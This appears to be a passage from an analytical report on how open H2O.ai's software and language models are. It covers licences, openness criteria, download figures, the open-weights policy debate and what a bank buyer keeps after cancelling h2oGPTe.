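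Outside contributions are harder to measure. Ecosyste.ms counts 271 contributors and 25,237 commits but does not separate H2O.ai's employees from volunteers. In June 2026 Snyk found 2,827 open issues and 44 proposed code changes awaiting a decision, only one of them new, but still rated the project's maintenance as healthy. The single new proposal may be a sign that employees do most of the work. If they do, few outsiders know the code well enough to run a fork.

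### MinIO and Redis

Two other companies have also recently changed what they offer for free. One is MinIO, which makes storage software that organisations run on their own servers. In 2025 it removed most of the administration functions from the free edition's web console but kept the AGPL licence. Later that year it stopped publishing ready-made free container images and put the free project into maintenance mode. H2O.ai's change resembles MinIO's first step because both reduced what the free product does without changing its licence.

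Redis, which makes an in-memory database, did the reverse in 2024, leaving the features in place and replacing its permissive licence with source-available terms. Developers backed by Amazon, Google and other companies continued the last open version under the name Valkey. In 2025 Redis added the AGPL as an option, which made new versions open source again, but under a stricter licence than the original.

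H2O.ai's approach can be more disruptive than Redis's for a bank that only uses software internally. Redis's new licence mainly restricted companies that wanted to sell Redis as a service, so the bank could have carried on as before. With H2O-3, the bank keeps all its legal rights but loses a working connection to Spark. MinIO and Redis both angered many of their users, but that doesn't show what H2O-3's users think. Valkey, the Redis fork, had sponsors with cloud businesses to protect, and a fork of H2O-3 would need to find its own sponsors.

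## In what sense H2O.ai's language models are open

Anyone who downloads H2O-3's source code has the whole program and can rebuild it. A language model has more parts, and a company can publish some and keep others:

- the application code, meaning the program around the model, such as a chat window with document search
- the weights, which let people run the model and train it further
- the training code, which produced the weights
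- the training data, which the model learned from

A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the company releases the other parts. Open-source AI must meet a stricter standard, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, published this standard in October 2024. Danube, the model family that H2O.ai trained itself, has open weights but does not meet the standard for open-source AI. Some of the company's earlier models, which it built on other groups' work, came closer.

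### h2oGPT and its base models

H2O.ai built h2oGPT in 2023 by fine-tuning other groups' base models, largely on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset that volunteers wrote. It did not train its own base model because Candel and colleagues expected better designs soon, and every change of design would have meant starting the training again.

Their main method, LoRA, leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a small correction. For each table of weights W that it adjusts, the fine-tuned model uses

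W′ = W + s × B × A

where B and A are two much smaller tables and s is a fixed scaling factor. In the h2oGPT version of Falcon, a model with about 40 billion parameters (individual weights), the corrections came to 55.5 million numbers, or 0.13% of the total. Everything else was the work of Falcon's developers, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

How open an h2oGPT model is therefore depends mostly on its base model. The versions with about 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters started from models by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had published its weights, training code and data. H2O.ai also published its fine-tuning code and data, so every part of these versions was initially public. Hosts later removed part of EleutherAI's data, a collection of pirated books, after a copyright complaint. The developers of Falcon, another base model, published its weights but only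 part of its training data.

H2O.ai also released versions of Meta's LLaMA with 30 and 65 billion parameters, which it marked non-commercial because Meta allowed only research use. But Candel and colleagues' example command for document chat runs the 30-billion version. A company that ran this command for office use would have broken Meta's terms.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

In *H2O Open Ecosystem for State-of-the-art Large Language Models*, a paper presented at a conference in December 2023, Candel, McKinney and colleagues (2023) described h2oGPT as a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote that their "code and models are licensed under fully permissive Apache 2.0 licenses".

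This is wrong for the largest model. H2O.ai calls it a "clone of Meta's Llama 2 70B" on its model card, *h2ogpt-4096-llama2-70b*, and mentions no further training. The chat version, *h2ogpt-4096-llama2-70b-chat*, carries Meta's Llama 2 licence, and a compressed copy, *h2ogpt-4096-llama2-70b-chat-4bit*, comes with a licence file and a use policy. A listing by the hosting company Featherless, *h2oai/h2ogpt-4096-llama2-70b-chat* (2023), dates the chat model to 9 August, four months before the conference.

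Llama 2's licence allows commercial use, unlike the original LLaMA's, but it has conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for permission. Nobody may use the model's output to improve a competing language model. Users must also avoid the uses Meta forbids, and anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence.

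H2O.ai could not have loosened these terms, because it cannot give others more rights than Meta gave it. Fine-tuning does not change this. In the LoRA formula, a fine-tuner can put any licence it likes on its own corrections, B and A, but nobody can run them without W, which still comes with Meta's terms. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, but Meta also makes users accept its terms as a contract. Other distributors pass the terms on too. For example, anyone who gets access through NVIDIA's *meta / llama2-70b* page agrees to Meta's licence and use policy.

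The sentence in the conference paper was probably a careless mistake, since H2O.ai labelled the chat models correctly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A bank's lawyers should rely on the licence file that comes with the weights.

### H2O.ai's own small models

H2O.ai's later models are much smaller, and the company trained most of their weights itself.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Base | Licence of the weights |
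|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2oGPT, EleutherAI versions | 2023 | 7, 12 and 20 billion | Pythia, GPT-NeoX | Apache 2.0 |
| h2oGPT, Falcon versions | 2023 | 7 and 40 billion | Falcon | Apache 2.0 |
| h2oGPT, research versions | 2023 | 30 and 65 billion | LLaMA | Non-commercial |
| h2oGPT, Llama 2 version | 2023 | 70 billion | Llama 2 | Llama 2 licence |
| Danube3 | July 2024 | 0.5 and 4 billion | None | Apache 2.0 |
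| Mississippi | October 2024 | 0.8 and 2 billion | Danube, InternViT | Apache 2.0 |

H2O.ai trained the larger Danube3 model on 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Pfeiffer, Singer and colleagues, 2024, *H2O-Danube3 Technical Report*). Web pages made up 90.6% of the text in the first stage of training, 81.7% in the second and 51.6% in a short last stage. Wikipedia, academic texts, synthetic texts and example instructions made up more of the text as the web share fell.

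On Hugging Face, *h2o-danube3-4b-base* has the tag "llama" next to its Apache 2.0 licence. Danube follows the general design of Meta's Llama but contains none of its weights, so Meta's licence does not apply.

Small models improved quickly in this period. Danube3's 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A year earlier, the 40-billion-parameter h2oGPT model had scored 54.2%.

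H2O.ai's page *H2O Danube and H2O Mississippi* describes both model families as trained from scratch. It also says that Mississippi, which reads images of documents such as forms and receipts, combines Danube with InternViT-300M, which processes the images and came from Shanghai AI Laboratory. "From scratch" therefore describes Danube more accurately than Mississippi.

H2O-Lightning-4B followed in October 2026. It is the kind of model Hugging Face calls a decision model, suited to tasks where a program needs a choice rather than a paragraph of text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who complains about a double charge. The system has to pick a team, rate the urgency and decide whether the customer wants a refund. As with the models above, a buyer should check Lightning's base model, data and code as well as its licence.

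### Danube against two standards

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks whether a skilled person could study a system and build a substantially equivalent one. Developers must describe the training data fully and list where others can get the public parts, but they need not release the data. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on more criteria, including documentation. The table compares both sets of criteria with what H2O.ai provides in its technical report and on its model pages.

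| Item | On whose list | Danube3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Both | Yes |
| Chat model weights | Both | Yes |
| Licence of the weights | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Data for the base model | Both | Types of text and their shares, but no list of sources |
| Data for the chat model | Both | Conversation pairs, with no dataset named |
| Training code | Both | LLM Studio for the chat version; none for the base model |
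| Code for filtering the data | OSI | None |
| Code documentation | Index | For LLM Studio only |
| Hardware and architecture | Index | Layer sizes, but no training hardware |
| Preprint or paper | Index | Technical report |
| Model card | Index | Yes |
| Datasheet describing the data | Index | None |

Danube meets the OSI's requirement on weights but not those on data and training code. The reviewers for the European Open Source AI Index comment "Only end model released" in the *H2O-Danube* entry, yet they link to the base weights of Danube3. They were rating the later version 3.1, so they probably mean that H2O.ai published only that version's chat model, *h2o-danube3.1-4b-chat*.

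In 2023 Candel and colleagues complained that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others provided no truly open-source models suitable for business "or even training data". Danube doesn't meet that standard either. Companies can publish more, since NVIDIA describes its Nemotron models as having open weights, training data and recipes. But NVIDIA is far richer than H2O.ai, and it sells the chips that others need to follow those recipes.

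A bank can sort customer emails using only the Apache 2.0 weights, but a researcher needs the training data to find out why the model treats some customers' names differently.

### From h2oGPT to h2oGPTe

In the README for the free h2oGPT application, Candel and colleagues list searching and summarising private documents offline, speech input and output, image generation, side-by-side comparison of models, and password logins. The application could also send questions to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, were experimental and worked best with OpenAI's models.

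According to H2O.ai's announcement *H2O.ai Debuts New Agentic AI Features* (2025), the paid h2oGPTe offers organisations agents for research and automation, role-based access, guardrails, detection of personal data, and a connection to Driverless AI. The free version has had no code changes since October 2025, and Ecosyste.ms lists 328 open issues, which nobody is likely to fix.

The paid platform runs closed models as well. It serves Danube and Mississippi alongside outside models and can choose a model for each request based on speed, cost and accuracy. Since 2025, H2O.ai's managed cloud has connected to Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

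H2O.ai sells its platform as sovereign AI, its term for AI that customers run on infrastructure they control. The term describes where the platform runs and who operates it, but implies little about which models it uses. A bank that wants no data to leave its network has to switch off any outside models or reach them through a trusted private connection.

### Stars and downloads

h2oGPT was popular with developers. Its repository has 11,957 stars, well above H2O-3's total, and 406 people have opened issues. Interest has since faded, and the project gained about 53 stars and four new issues in the year to autumn 2026.

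Danube drew less attention than Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. About five months after release, Danube's 4-billion-parameter base model had 20 likes on Hugging Face. In 2026, Qwen3.8-27B got more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page.

The Mississippi models have the most impressive download figures. In *H2O.ai's Small Vision-Language Models Surpass 2.4 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026), the company reports that each model is downloaded more than a million times a month, more than a year after release. Their growth is less clear, because the headline figure in March was over one million a month, but H2O.ai gave it as over two million in its summary of that announcement.

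Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a server that fetches Mississippi every time it restarts adds to the count. One company with a badly configured test system could account for thousands of downloads. The count doesn't show how many people use the model, whether they keep it, or whether any of them pay H2O.ai. In *H2O.ai H2OVL Mississippi Models Shatter Milestone* (2026), the company took the March figure as a sign that "Sovereign AI is now mainstream", which is far more than a download count can support.

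The benchmark results are a better reason to try the models. The smaller one scored 274 out of 300 on the text-recognition part of OCRBench, ahead of a rival with 26 billion parameters. The larger one scored 782 out of 1,000 on the full test. H2O.ai describes this as "within a point" of Qwen2-VL-2B's 797, but the difference is 15 points. These comparisons date from the models' release, and competitors have since advanced. IBM now offers document models with 500 million and 2 billion parameters, also under Apache 2.0.

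### Open weights as a policy question

Ambati wrote in 2023 that every organisation needs to own its GPT, just as it needs to own its data. Candel and colleagues argued that year that a company that runs its own model keeps sensitive data in-house, avoids usage fees, can change the model, and does not depend on a supplier's servers staying up.

By 2026 H2O.ai was also applying its argument for open models to nations. According to *H2O.ai Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), the company joined NVIDIA and others in August in a group that develops open security tools for software and AI agents. It also backed the principles of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, though it did not say it had signed. In H2O.ai's summary, those principles include a role for open models in strengthening safety, cybersecurity, innovation and AI sovereignty. Members of the alliance have commercial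 reasons to support open models. NVIDIA, an investor in H2O.ai, sells chips to organisations that run their own models, and H2O.ai sells those organisations its platform.

PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* (2026) reports that Chinese labs led open-weight AI for most of 2026, which helps explain the letter's title. H2O.ai is an example of how mixed the supply of open models is, since its Mississippi model uses a Chinese vision encoder.

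Critics of open weights point out that nobody can recall them once they are released. If a closed model turns out to help people build weapons or break into computers, its owner can block those uses or switch it off. With open weights, copies stay in circulation, and anyone can remove the safeguards with further training.

This is a serious objection to releasing the most capable models, but a weak one to releasing Danube. Someone planning an attack can download far stronger models, so withdrawing a 4-billion-parameter model from 2024 would protect almost nobody. The objection does matter for ordinary defects. If Danube turned out to repeat people's private details, H2O.ai could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

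The objection about missing data applies fully to small models. H2O.ai argues that open weights give organisations more visibility into the models they use. Open weights do let outsiders test a model as much as they like and examine its internal workings. But without the training data, outsiders cannot easily check whether it contained personal records, copyrighted books or questions from the benchmarks on which Danube scores well.

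Models of this size also contribute little to H2O.ai's claims about national leadership. The argument about cost and privacy is much stronger, because a small model can run on a laptop. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter Danube averaged 86.1% accuracy on four text-sorting tasks after fine-tuning, and the 500-million-parameter version averaged 84.4%. A bank that sorts a million emails a month may well accept a 1.7-point drop in accuracy to use a model an eighth of the size.

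H2O.ai also reports that an unnamed North American telecom company cut its token costs tenfold by moving to a small fine-tuned model, but H2O.ai doesn't give the cost of the hardware. Large open models offer similar savings. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, open models are two to five months behind the best closed models and cost a tenth as much. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 from the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

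The gap of two to five months applies to the best open models, and Danube3 dates from July 2024. The short gap therefore supports using open weights in general but weakens the case for Danube, since a customer who wants both control and near-frontier quality can run another developer's open model. h2oGPTe's customers do not need to choose Danube.

### What a buyer owns

Ambati said in the August announcement that "Sovereign AI is only possible with open weights". This claim is too strong if sovereignty means keeping data on one's own premises, because Google sells its closed Gemini models on servers with no internet connection. With open weights, a customer also has the right to keep running the model after the contract ends.

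H2O Cascade is an H2O.ai tool for making small models. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, labels a set of examples. Cascade then trains a small model on them, by default the 500-million-parameter Danube model, and the customer runs the result on its own machines. H2O.ai promises "no vendor terms that can change under you". But the frontier model used for labelling may be subject to another vendor's terms, so the customer has to check that they allow its output to be used for training. In 2023, Candel and colleagues could not train h2oGPT on GPT-4's answers because OpenAI's terms of service prohibited it.

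Suppose the bank uses Mississippi to read loan applications and h2oGPTe to let staff ask questions about them. If it cancels its subscription, it keeps Mississippi's weights and can run them with free software such as vLLM or llama.cpp. It can still fine-tune language models in the free LLM Studio.

Under H2O.ai's standard terms, however, the customer must delete h2oGPTe, losing its document search, access controls, guardrails, agents and routing between models, along with any automation the customer's staff built on the platform's API. Replacing these would probably take its engineers much longer than swapping one small model for another. The free h2oGPT would once have been the obvious fallback, but anyone who adopts it now has to maintain it on their own.
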